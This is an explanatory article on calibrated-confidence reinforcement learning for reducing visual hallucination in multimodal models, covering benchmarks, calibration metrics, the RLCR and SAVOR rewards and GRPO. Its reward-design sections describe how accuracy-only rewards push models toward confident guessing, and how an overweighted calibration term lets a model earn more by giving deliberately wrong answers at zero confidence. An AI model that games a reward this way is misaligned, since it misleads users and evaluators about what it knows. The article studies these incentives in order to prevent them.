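# Confidence-calibrated reinforcement learning for reducing visual hallucination in multimodal language models

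## What are visual hallucination and calibrated confidence?

A vision-language model (also called an MLLM, LVLM or VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. Such models caption photographs, answer questions about charts and transcribe street signs. They also make claims about objects, attributes, counts or relations that the image does not support, which researchers call visual hallucination. The false claims are worded as fluently and confidently as the true ones, so a reader who cannot check the image, such as a blind user or another program, has little basis for telling them apart.

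Confidence-calibrated reinforcement learning is one response to visual hallucination. It trains a model to give, with each answer, the probability that the answer is right, and rewards it when those probabilities match the outcomes. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims to which it assigns a 70% probability are right.

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs asleep under a blue umbrella on a beach, and a model writes, "On a beach, three dogs sleep beside a red umbrella and a surfboard." The surfboard is an object error because there is none in the photograph. "Red" is an attribute error because the umbrella is blue. "Three" is a count error, and "beside" is a relation error because the dogs are under the umbrella. These distinctions matter because the standard tests cover the four kinds of error unevenly, and a method that reduces object errors may leave attribute errors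 unchanged.

### How an image becomes words

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design of a multimodal language model as having three parts: a vision encoder that turns pixels into lists of numbers, a language model, and an alignment network between them. Developers first train the encoder on images and the language model on text, then align the two on captioned images, and finally fine-tune the combined model on instructions that refer to images.

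LLaVA, an open model used in much of the early research, has an encoder that cuts the image into square patches 14 pixels wide and computes features for each patch. A single linear layer (one matrix multiplication) then maps those features into the space in which the language model represents words. An image of 336 by 336 pixels produces a 24 by 24 grid of patches, so the language model receives 576 image tokens alongside the question and processes them as it does words. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) keeps this design in its own version of the model.

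From there the model writes as any language model does, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of each token depends on the image, the question and the words so far. Nothing in this procedure requires the nouns to be based on the image. If the patches carry only weak evidence about what lies next to the dogs, the text still makes some continuations likely, such as "surfboard" after "beach" and "umbrella". This expectation from text alone is called the language prior.

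Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, trained two models, one to predict objects from the image alone and one to predict the next word from the previous words alone, and checked which one shared a captioning system's mistakes. For a picture of a plate of broccoli, the captioning system mentioned a fork that wasn't there. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the text model's top prediction for the last word was "fork". Across the systems they compared, those that hallucinated more also tended to make errors like the text model's.

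Li and colleagues found the same pattern in the first generation of vision-language models. They used COCO, a collection of photographs labeled with 80 kinds of object, from which developers had built most of the training instructions. Across four models, on average 42% to 55% of the objects a model invented in an image were among the ten most common in COCO. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables. A question can also lead a model to hallucinate by assuming something that isn't in the image. In an example from Sun and colleagues, LLaVA was asked the gender of a motorcycle's rider and answered that the rider was a woman, though nobody was on the motorcycle.

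Language priors explain only some visual hallucinations. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separates language hallucination, where the model reaches a conclusion without using the image, from visual illusion, where it uses the image but misreads it. Language hallucination is the harder problem for confidence, because the prior that produces the wrong word can also make the model confident in it. *SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why calibration for images must be tied to visual evidence. It is the fullest direct test so far of confidence-calibrated training against visual hallucination, and it still lists language priors that contradict the image among the failures that remained after training.

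### Errors in the strongest models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are now years old, and the best current ones are far better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the errors that remain. Their exam has 544 elementary prompts in families of four, each family built from one seed question. For example, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

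The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a family of prompts counted only if the model got it right across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the model with 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less on visual perception than on text and symbols.

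These figures are not error rates for ordinary photographs, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question for the exam only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts. The exam also covers all kinds of perception errors, from miscounting objects to inventing them. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the preceding six months. Still, *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 perception questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

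A confidence number could be useful when a model is right on some tries and wrong on others. A model that gets a picture right on three tries out of four is unsure about it, but a single firm answer doesn't show that uncertainty.

### Token, span and answer confidence

A language model produces one kind of confidence as it generates text, which is the probability it assigns to each token. This probability measures how likely a word is to come next, rather than how likely the claim is to be true. "Sofa" and "couch" split the probability between them, although either would be right. "Surfboard" may get a high probability because text about beaches often mentions surfboards, even when the image doesn't show one.

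Stated confidence is a number that the model writes as part of its output. Ding and colleagues use answer confidence, which is one number between 0 and 1 for the whole answer, and span confidence, which is a number for a single phrase that can be checked against the picture, such as "red umbrella". An answer can include several span confidences. (Ding and colleagues write "token" confidence in the abstract, but in the paper they define it for spans.) For the beach caption, a well-trained model might write 0.9 for "beach", 0.6 for "three dogs" and 0.2 for "surfboard".

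Confidence in the whole answer and confidence in each span are nearly the same for a yes/no question, but they can differ widely for a caption. If a caption makes four independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. An answer confidence of 0.66 would then be calibrated, and so would a confidence of 0.9 on every span. The meaning of answer confidence for long output therefore depends on what the scorer counts as a right answer.

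A model generates its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its answer. Ordinary training does nothing to ensure that answers given with a confidence of 0.9 are correct nine times in ten. A calibration reward is meant to train the model to do this.

### Four measures on ten answers

Researchers judge a model's confidence with several measures, which can give conflicting results. Suppose a model answers ten short questions about pictures. It gives a confidence of 0.9 for five answers, four of which are right; 0.6 for three, two of which are right; and 0.3 for the last two, both of which are wrong. Six of the ten answers are right, so the error rate is 40%.

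Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The scorer sorts answers into bins by stated confidence (Ding and colleagues use 15), takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers. The gaps here are 0.10, 0.067 and 0.30, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.067 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.13. Because the gaps are absolute, the slight underconfidence in the middle bin adds to the ECE just as overconfidence would.

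The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so it needs no bins. The four right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81. The two right answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each and the wrong one 0.36, and the two wrong answers at 0.3 contribute 0.09 each. The total is 1.71, nearly half of it from the wrong answer at 0.9, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.171.

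AUROC measures sorting. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher number in 16 of them, six are ties and two go the wrong way, so the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. A value of 0.5 is what random numbers would achieve. (Ding and colleagues describe theirs as the AUROC of one minus confidence as a detector of hallucination, which gives the same figure.)

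Error at a fixed coverage is the measure closest to how a model is used in practice. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and the scorer lowers it by dropping the least confident answers first. At 90% coverage, the scorer drops one of the two answers with confidence 0.3, which leaves three errors in nine answers, or 33%. At 50% coverage, only the answers with confidence 0.9 remain, and the error rate is 20%.

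Now keep the ten answers and change only the numbers attached to them:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Error at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, as above | 0.13 | 0.171 | 0.79 | 33% |
| 0.6 on every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 40% on average |
| 0.99 on right answers, 0.98 on wrong ones | 0.386 | 0.384 | 1.00 | 33% |

The model in the second row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence always equals its average success rate, so a user cannot use it to identify the four wrong answers. A low ECE alone therefore does not show that a model can distinguish its hallucinations from its correct answers. The Brier score also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it is better in the first row despite the worse calibration there.

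In the third row, the confidence scores rank every correct answer above every wrong one, but they are far from the actual rates of correct answers. Someone who knew to set the threshold between 0.98 and 0.99 could remove every error, while a rule such as "decline below 0.5" would remove none. A fixed threshold needs confidence that both ranks answers well and matches how often they are correct, so a paper that trains for confidence should report at least one measure of each.

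### How large can ECE get?

The following bound is our derivation, from the definition of ECE alone. It helps in reading published figures. Let bin b hold n_b of the N answers, with accuracy a_b and mean stated confidence c_b. Then

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |c_b − a_b|.

Assume that the model is never underconfident, so that c_b is at least a_b in every bin. No confidence can exceed 1, so the gap c_b − a_b is at most 1 − a_b. Therefore

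ECE ≤ Σ (n_b / N) × (1 − a_b) = error rate,

because 1 − a_b is the share of wrong answers in the bin, and the weighted shares add up to the share of wrong answers overall. The two sides are equal only when the model states 1.0 on everything. The third row of the table comes close, with an ECE of 0.386 against an error rate of 0.40.

A model that gets 10% of its answers wrong cannot have an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.10 through overconfidence alone, even if it always states 100% confidence. If a paper reports a higher ECE on the same questions, the model must have been underconfident on some group of answers, meaning it was right more often than its stated confidence implied.

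The other possibility is a scoring artefact. Ding and colleagues, for example, record a confidence of 1.0 and a format error whenever an output omits the confidence field. The 1.0 does not break the bound by itself, since it is a permitted confidence. But if a format error also makes a right answer count as wrong when the scorer computes ECE, and not when it computes accuracy, the ECE can exceed the published error rate without the model being underconfident. Computing the two figures on different questions would have the same effect.

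### What the benchmarks measure

**POPE**, introduced by Li and colleagues, asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Its common version uses 500 COCO photographs and asks six questions about each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen at random in one variant and are the most frequent objects in COCO in another. In the "adversarial" variant, they are the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture, which makes it the strongest test of whether a model relies on its language prior. The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes").

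On a balanced test, where "yes" is the correct answer to half of the questions, F1 puts an upper limit on the error rate. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + errors), where TP is the number of correct "yes" answers. TP cannot exceed half of the questions, so the error rate is at most 1/F1 − 1 (our derivation). For example, an F1 of 90% means an error rate of at most 11.1%.

Some of POPE's labels are wrong. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 images. Among questions labelled "yes", 9.3% were mislabelled and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% among those labelled "no". COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and had missed people behind glass. Correcting the labels changed the F1 ranking of 17 models considerably. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth, and Ovis2-4B rose from third to first. Differences of a point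 or two on the original POPE are therefore not very reliable.

Label errors also distort confidence measures. By our calculation, a model that perceived every image perfectly and always stated a confidence of 1.0 would still have an ECE of at least 0.055 on POPE's original labels, even if every ambiguous question were scored in its favor. In *SpecLook* (2026), a method for models that zoom into parts of an image, the reliability scores for the same answers had an AUROC of 80.5% with POPE's labels and 89.6% with RePOPE's. Of 234 answers that the system gave after a single view and that were wrong under POPE's labels, 137 were right under RePOPE's and 41 were removed as ambiguous.

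**CHAIR**, from Rohrbach and colleagues, scores free-form captions by dividing the number of invented objects by the number of objects mentioned. A second version gives the share of captions with at least one invented object. The beach caption names dogs, an umbrella and a surfboard, one of which is invented, so it scores one in three. Its errors in count, colour and position do not affect the score.

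A model can also lower its CHAIR score by writing less, without perceiving the image more accurately. "Dogs on a beach", for example, scores zero. Li and colleagues gave LLaVA two prompts with nearly the same meaning, one for a "short caption" and one for a "brief description". The second produced captions about 40% longer, and CHAIR rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of length better in *AMBER* by cutting the same responses off at different points. Longer pieces covered more real objects but also contained invented ones more often.

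**AMBER** pairs CHAIR with Cover, the share of the objects in an image that the caption mentions. Each model describes all 1,004 images, which are annotated for 337 kinds of object. Both measures are needed because a model that invents objects more often may also mention more of the objects that are there. In the original results, GPT-4V invented at least one object in 30.7% of its descriptions, compared with 23.6% for Qwen-VL, but it covered 67.1% of the objects, compared with 49.4%.

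AMBER also has more than 14,000 yes/no questions on existence, attributes (state, number and action) and relations (only whether two objects touch). It scores these by F1 on the questions whose true answer is "no". Only the yes/no questions test attributes and relations, so a caption that wrongly calls an umbrella red is not penalized. The automatic word matching also makes mistakes, such as counting the "water" in "water bottle" as an invented object.

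**HallusionBench** has 346 images and 1,129 yes/no questions, many of them in pairs where an expert has edited the image to change the right answer. A model that answers from memory about the sizes of Texas and New Mexico will fail when the map has been altered. Guan and colleagues report accuracy over all questions (aAcc), the share of images with every question right (fAcc), and the share of questions right on every version of the image (qAcc). qAcc is much the strictest. In 2023 GPT-4V reached 31.42% on it, and no other model reached 16%. Random guessing would score about half on aAcc. An uncertain answer counts as right only for questions that come without an image, so a model that declines to answer about a hard image is marked wrong.

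**MMHal-Bench**, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 open questions, 12 in each of eight categories such as counting, relation and attribute. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6, and a grade below 3 counts as hallucination. GPT-4 doesn't receive the image. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) describes it as working from a list of the objects in the picture and a human reference answer. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports a manual check of wins and losses that disagreed with GPT-4's grade in about 20% of cases.

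*SHIELD* (2025) notes that the original judge, a March 2023 version of GPT-4, is no longer available. Later papers use different judges, so their scores are not directly comparable. The benchmark also has only 96 questions, so at a hallucination rate near 50%, the standard error from sampling is about five percentage points by our calculation.

**MME** (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is mostly used to check that reducing hallucination has not harmed a model's other abilities. It has two questions for each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Ten of its 14 subtasks test perception, including existence, count, position and colour, and four test cognition, such as arithmetic and translation. Each subtask's score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly. The maximum is therefore 200 points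 per subtask, or 2,000 for perception and 800 for cognition. A model that always answers "yes" scores 50 on a subtask, because it gets half of the questions right but never both questions for the same image.

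## How does a reward make a model state honest confidence?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own sampled outputs. A scoring rule gives each output a number, the reward, and the training algorithm makes outputs with high rewards more likely. This makes the model's stated confidence more honest only if the reward depends on that confidence, which the usual reward does not.

### Why accuracy-only training encourages guessing

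The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model can't make out the colour of a distant umbrella, and "blue" has a 30% chance of being right. Answering "blue" earns 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The reward therefore favours guessing, however small the chance of being right. It also ignores confidence, so "blue, 99% sure" earns the same as "blue, 30% sure".

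Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this incentive to explain why hallucinations survive the later stages of training. They compare language models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. They prove that if a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the model believes. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

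Their argument is mainly about benchmarks, which influence models indirectly because developers use them to choose which version to keep. An accuracy-only reward uses the same grading to update the model's weights directly, so the incentive should be at least as strong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and made each model answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, in Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. When they subtracted a point for each error, Gemini's average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

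Both papers propose deducting points for errors and telling the model how many. If a right answer earns one point, an error loses t/(1 − t) points, and declining scores zero, an answer with chance p of being right earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error loses three points, and only answers with more than a 75% chance of being right are worth giving. A rule like this can teach a model when to answer, but it doesn't require the model to state a probability.

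### What accuracy-only training does to confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared how accuracy-only training and their own reward, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), affect the confidence a model states. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model. The main training set was 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which needs facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested the trained models on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

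| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Ordinary training improved calibration on the kind of questions used in training and worsened it on others, although Damani and colleagues summarize the result as ordinary training hurting calibration. After training on HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on that dataset but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on the six others. In a second experiment, with 15,000 mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.26 on mathematics and rose from 0.45 to 0.49 elsewhere.

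The bound from the previous section explains this, because overconfidence can raise ECE to the full error rate only if the model states 1.0 on everything. After accuracy-only training, the error rate and ECE were both 0.37 on HotpotQA and both 0.46 on the other datasets. The AUROC of 0.50 was no better than chance. So the model stated near-certainty every time, and its ECE on HotpotQA improved only because it got more answers right. If the untrained model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 0.93 in both cases (our calculation), and training raised it to about 1.

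The comparison has one weakness, which is that the accuracy-trained model had never learned to state a confidence. The researchers got one by adding a request for a number after its answer. But even when they used the longer RLCR prompt to ask the model to analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.34.

Ding and colleagues report a similar effect with images. Training InternVL3-8B, one of the two vision-language models in their main tests of SAVOR, for accuracy alone raised its ECE on the adversarial POPE questions from 0.175 to 0.272. The 0.272 is hard to interpret because overconfidence alone could produce it only if the model's F1 on those questions were below 79% (our derivation), and it was 89.2%.

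### Why a squared penalty makes honesty pay

RLCR keeps the point for a right answer and subtracts the squared gap between confidence and outcome:

reward = a − (c − a)²

Here a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence. The squared difference between a and c is the Brier score of a single answer.

Let p be the chance that the answer is right. The squared gap is then (1 − c)² with probability p and c² with probability 1 − p. Its expected value is

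p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model can't change the last term by choosing a different c. The first term is zero when c = p and positive otherwise, so the model loses least by stating the true chance. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain gap |c − a|, the expected loss would be p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c, which is linear in c and so lowest at c = 0 or c = 1 (our derivation). At p = 0.7, the expected loss would be 0.30 for a stated confidence of 1.0 and 0.42 for an honest 0.7. Training on that penalty would push the model to state 0 or 1 every time.

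Adding the point for a right answer gives an expected reward of p² − (c − p)². When confidence is honest (c = p), the expected reward is p², which grows with p, so the most likely answer still gets the highest reward. If "blue" has a 60% chance of being right and "red" 30%, answering with honest confidence gives an expected reward of 0.36 for "blue" and 0.09 for "red". Overstating the confidence in "blue" as 0.9 reduces its expected reward to 0.27. Damani and colleagues prove that honest confidence is best for any given answer, and that the most likely answer is best when confidence is honest.

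The umbrella in a given photograph either is blue or isn't, so a 60% chance that it's blue describes the model's evidence. Among all the training images in which the umbrella looks about as blurred to the model as it does here, "blue" may be right six times in ten. The model can't tell those images apart, so the best it can do is state 0.6 for all of them.

The RLCR reward is also directly linked to the exam scoring of Kalai and colleagues. In one version, a right answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and declining earns t. Suppose the examiner draws t at random between 0 and 1 after the model has stated its confidence c, and counts the model as answering only if c is above t. Averaged over t, the score is ac + (1 − c²)/2, which equals ½ + ½[a − (c − a)²] (our derivation). Apart from a constant and a scale factor, the RLCR reward is therefore the average exam score over every possible threshold.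 If a model does well on this reward, users can apply whatever threshold suits them to its stated confidence.

The trained model came close to this ideal on the kind of question it was trained on, with an ECE of 0.03 and almost no loss of accuracy. Its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved less. A model that stated 0.62 confidence in every HotpotQA answer would have an ECE of about zero and a Brier score of 0.235 (our calculation), compared with RLCR's Brier score of 0.21. The accuracy-trained model's probabilities for its own answer tokens ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.69, but their ECE was 0.36.

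On the other datasets, RLCR halved the untrained model's ECE to 0.21, which is still a large error. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidence in each distinct answer, the total was near 1 on HotpotQA, as it should be, but above 1 on unfamiliar datasets.

RLCR changes the reward and also prompts the model to write a short analysis of its uncertainty before giving its confidence. Most of the gain came from the reward. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, still far below the accuracy-trained model's 0.34 with the analysis. Training a second model to judge the first one's answers worked nearly as well as RLCR with the analysis on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07, and somewhat less well on other datasets, at 0.24. It also requires running two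 large models.

### How much weight can calibration carry?

The argument that the most likely answer earns the highest reward depends on how the two parts of the reward are weighted. If λ is the weight on the squared penalty, an answer given with honest confidence earns p − λp(1 − p) on average. With λ = 2 this is p(2p − 1), which is below zero for any p between 0 and 0.5 (our derivation). An answer that is certainly wrong, such as "banana" for the colour of the umbrella, earns zero if the model gives it with a confidence of 0. An honest best guess with a 25% chance of being right earns −0.125 on average, so the model would get a higher average reward by answering "banana".

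In general, a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward on average than an honest one whenever p is between 0 and 1 − 1/λ. The largest safe weight λ is therefore 1, the value RLCR uses. Damani and colleagues prove the same limit and warn that rewarding calibration alone may teach a model to give wrong answers with zero confidence.

The limit also rules out some other proper scoring rules. The logarithmic score, which forecasters often use, penalizes a wrong answer by −log(1 − c). This penalty grows without bound as c approaches 1, so no finite bonus for right answers can offset it in every case. If the bonus and the score have equal weight, an answer given with honest confidence needs about a 65% chance of being right to get a higher expected reward than an answer that is sure to be wrong and is given with confidence 0 (our calculation).

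Ding and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 on the calibration part of SAVOR's reward. ECE fell sharply as the weight first rose from zero, but too large a weight slightly lowered F1 on POPE. A weight of around 1 gave the best balance.

This fits the limit, but deliberate errors probably did not cause the drop in F1. On POPE's yes/no questions, if the likelier answer has probability p of being correct, the other has probability 1 − p. When the model is honest about its confidence in either answer, the likelier one earns 2p − 1 more on average, whatever the weight on calibration (our derivation), so the model gains nothing by deliberately choosing the other. However, SAVOR's training data included open-ended questions, where the loophole exists, and habits learned there could carry over. A simpler possible explanation is that a heavier calibration term makes correctness a smaller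 share of the total reward.

### How GRPO turns rewards into training

RLCR and SAVOR both use Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the model samples a group of complete outputs, called rollouts (eight in SAVOR, 32 in RLCR). Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO then makes the tokens of rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those of rollouts with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage. The group mean replaces the separate network that PPO, an older method, trains to predict the expected reward.

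Suppose four rollouts answer the same question with the confidences in the table, and two of the answers are correct. The mean RLCR reward is 0.245 and the standard deviation is 0.725.

| Rollout | Accuracy-only reward | Advantage | RLCR reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence 0.9 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Right, confidence 0.6 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.9 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.81 | −1.45 |
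| Wrong, confidence 0.2 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.04 | −0.39 |

Accuracy-only training treats the two wrong answers alike. With the RLCR reward, training discourages the confident wrong answer more than three times as strongly as the hesitant one. Being right matters most in both cases, since even the hesitant right answer gets a large positive advantage.

Subtracting the mean does not affect which confidence is best, but dividing by the standard deviation can. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half of the rollouts in a large group state 0.7 while the other half state 0.9. The average squared penalty is 0.04 lower for the honest 0.7. But when a group has only two different rewards, split evenly, the advantages after division are always +1 and −1, so the small gain from stating 0.9 when the event happens counts as much as the larger loss when it doesn't. The rollouts at 0.9 therefore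 get +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in the rest, for an average of +0.4, while the honest rollouts average −0.4 (our derivation).

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this effect when training with a logarithmic reward on a small artificial task with known probabilities. Standard GRPO drove the predictions to the lowest or highest value available, with an ECE of 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments, ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy hardly changed in either case, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem. They also calculated that the squared penalty produces the same bias, but did not train a model with it.

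Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extend the analysis to forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. They prove that subtracting the group mean preserves the direction of the expected update, while the division can make forecasts too extreme, too flat or biased toward particular outcomes.

RLCR leaves out the division, but SAVOR keeps it. Ding and colleagues justify the normalization by saying that hard prompts should not compete directly with easy ones, but subtracting the mean already prevents this. It is unclear how much the division harms SAVOR, and SAVOR's ablations do not include a run without it. In the forecasting experiments, all the rollouts in a group share one outcome, which is whether the event happened, while in SAVOR each rollout gives its own answer, which may be right or wrong. The two situations match when all eight rollouts give the same answer, which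 is probably common for easy yes/no questions.

### SAVOR's output format and first stage

A SAVOR model writes its reasoning, answer, answer confidence and span confidences as ordinary text, so it needs no new components. Ding and colleagues also tried a separate numerical output for confidence. It lowered ECE slightly, from 0.085 to 0.081, but also lowered F1 on POPE from 92.4% to 90.8%.

Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model produces, and a model that has never seen this format would rarely produce it by chance. The first stage therefore teaches the format by supervised training on 50,000 examples from LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images. Ding and colleagues create confidence labels for these examples by sampling five responses to each prompt. The label for a phrase is the share of responses that support it, so a surfboard mentioned in one of the five responses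 gets 0.2. Annotations of the objects or text in the image can also raise a label. The label for the whole answer comes from the known correct answer if there is one, and otherwise from agreement among the samples.

These labels measure consistency, which is only a rough guide to truth. If the language prior leads the model to mention a surfboard in all five captions, the surfboard can get a label of 1.0 even if the image has none. This stage is used only to make the format stable and is not expected to reduce hallucination.

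The training loss adds the squared errors of the stated confidences to the usual loss for predicting the next token. The method reads each confidence from the generated text before computing its error, and an error computed that way gives no direct signal for adjusting the weights. The paper doesn't explain how the method solves this problem.

RLCR does not need a supervised training stage. Damani and colleagues added one to their mathematics experiment, using 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis. ECE on mathematics improved from 0.10 to 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because this training overwrote some of what the model had learned earlier.

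### A bonus that cancels out

SAVOR's second stage is GRPO on about 100,000 prompts. The reward for each rollout is

accuracy + 1.0 × calibration + 0.5 × abstention + 0.2 × span − 0.05 × length.

The abstention term rewards or penalizes declining to answer, and the span term applies a squared penalty to the confidence of each phrase. The calibration term, which concerns the whole answer, is

−(c − a)² + 0.5 × (ECE of previous group − ECE of current group).

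The RLCR reward consists of the accuracy term and the squared penalty. At the answer level, SAVOR adds the bonus for lowering the group's ECE. Ding and colleagues intend this bonus to reward the whole group's progress and to smooth out noise in the individual penalties.

By our derivation, however, the bonus as printed has no effect on training. Every rollout in a group gets the same bonus, B, so the group mean also rises by B, and subtracting the mean removes the bonus. The standard deviation doesn't change either. In the example with four rollouts, adding 0.1 to each reward would raise the mean from 0.245 to 0.345 and leave all four advantages unchanged.

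The published ablation, which removes parts of the method one at a time, nevertheless credits the bonus with a substantial effect:

| Calibration term | ECE | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty and group bonus | 0.085 | 92.4% |
| Squared penalty only | 0.139 | 91.9% |
| Group bonus only | 0.188 | 92.1% |
| Neither | 0.268 | 91.8% |

If the bonus cancelled out, the first two rows should match apart from random variation, and so should the last two. Ding and colleagues average their results over three random seeds but do not report the spread, so it's hard to say whether chance could explain the gaps of 0.054 and 0.080. The ECE in the last row is also too high to come from overconfidence alone, the same problem noted above for accuracy-only training.

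The code may differ from the equations. It might normalize rewards across many prompts, or add the bonus after normalization. Adding the bonus afterward would make every rollout in a group whose ECE had fallen more likely, including the overconfident ones. The paper doesn't link to code that would settle the question.

Even a bonus that did affect training might not encourage honest confidence. The method sorts eight rollouts into 15 bins, and if each lands in a separate bin, the group's ECE is the average of |c − a|, the gap between stated confidence and correctness (our derivation). This is the unsquared penalty, which favours stating a confidence of 0 or 1.

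The squared penalty has firmer support. It should work for mathematical reasons, and in RLCR it reduced ECE to 0.03 on familiar questions without a group bonus. In SAVOR's ablation, adding it to the bonus lowered ECE from 0.188 to 0.085 and left F1 on POPE nearly unchanged.

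## How is confidence tied to the image and to single claims?

A squared penalty rewards calibrated confidence, but a model can be calibrated while using very little information. If it usually gets colour questions right and often gets counting questions wrong, it may learn to state the same confidence level for every question of a given type, whatever the picture shows.

### Confidence that ignores the picture

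Suppose half of the questions ask about colours, where a model is right 90% of the time, and half ask for counts, where it is right 50% of the time. If the model states 0.9 after every colour and 0.5 after every count, its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is 0.17, compared with 0.21 for a constant 0.7, and its AUROC is 0.74 (our calculation). Those would be respectable results in a paper, but the model states the same confidence for every count, whether the picture is clear or cluttered, so its confidence doesn't help identify which counts are wrong.

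The squared penalty does give the model some incentive to use the image. Suppose half of the pictures in the counting questions are clear, with 90% of answers right, and half are cluttered, with 10% right. Stating 0.9 and 0.1, rather than 0.5 for every picture, cuts the average penalty on counts from 0.25 to 0.09. But the model has to learn this from its own rollouts, and differences between types of question are probably much easier to learn. The reward for accuracy has a similar gap. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attend to Evidence* that a reward based only on the final answer doesn't indicate which parts of the image justify that answer.

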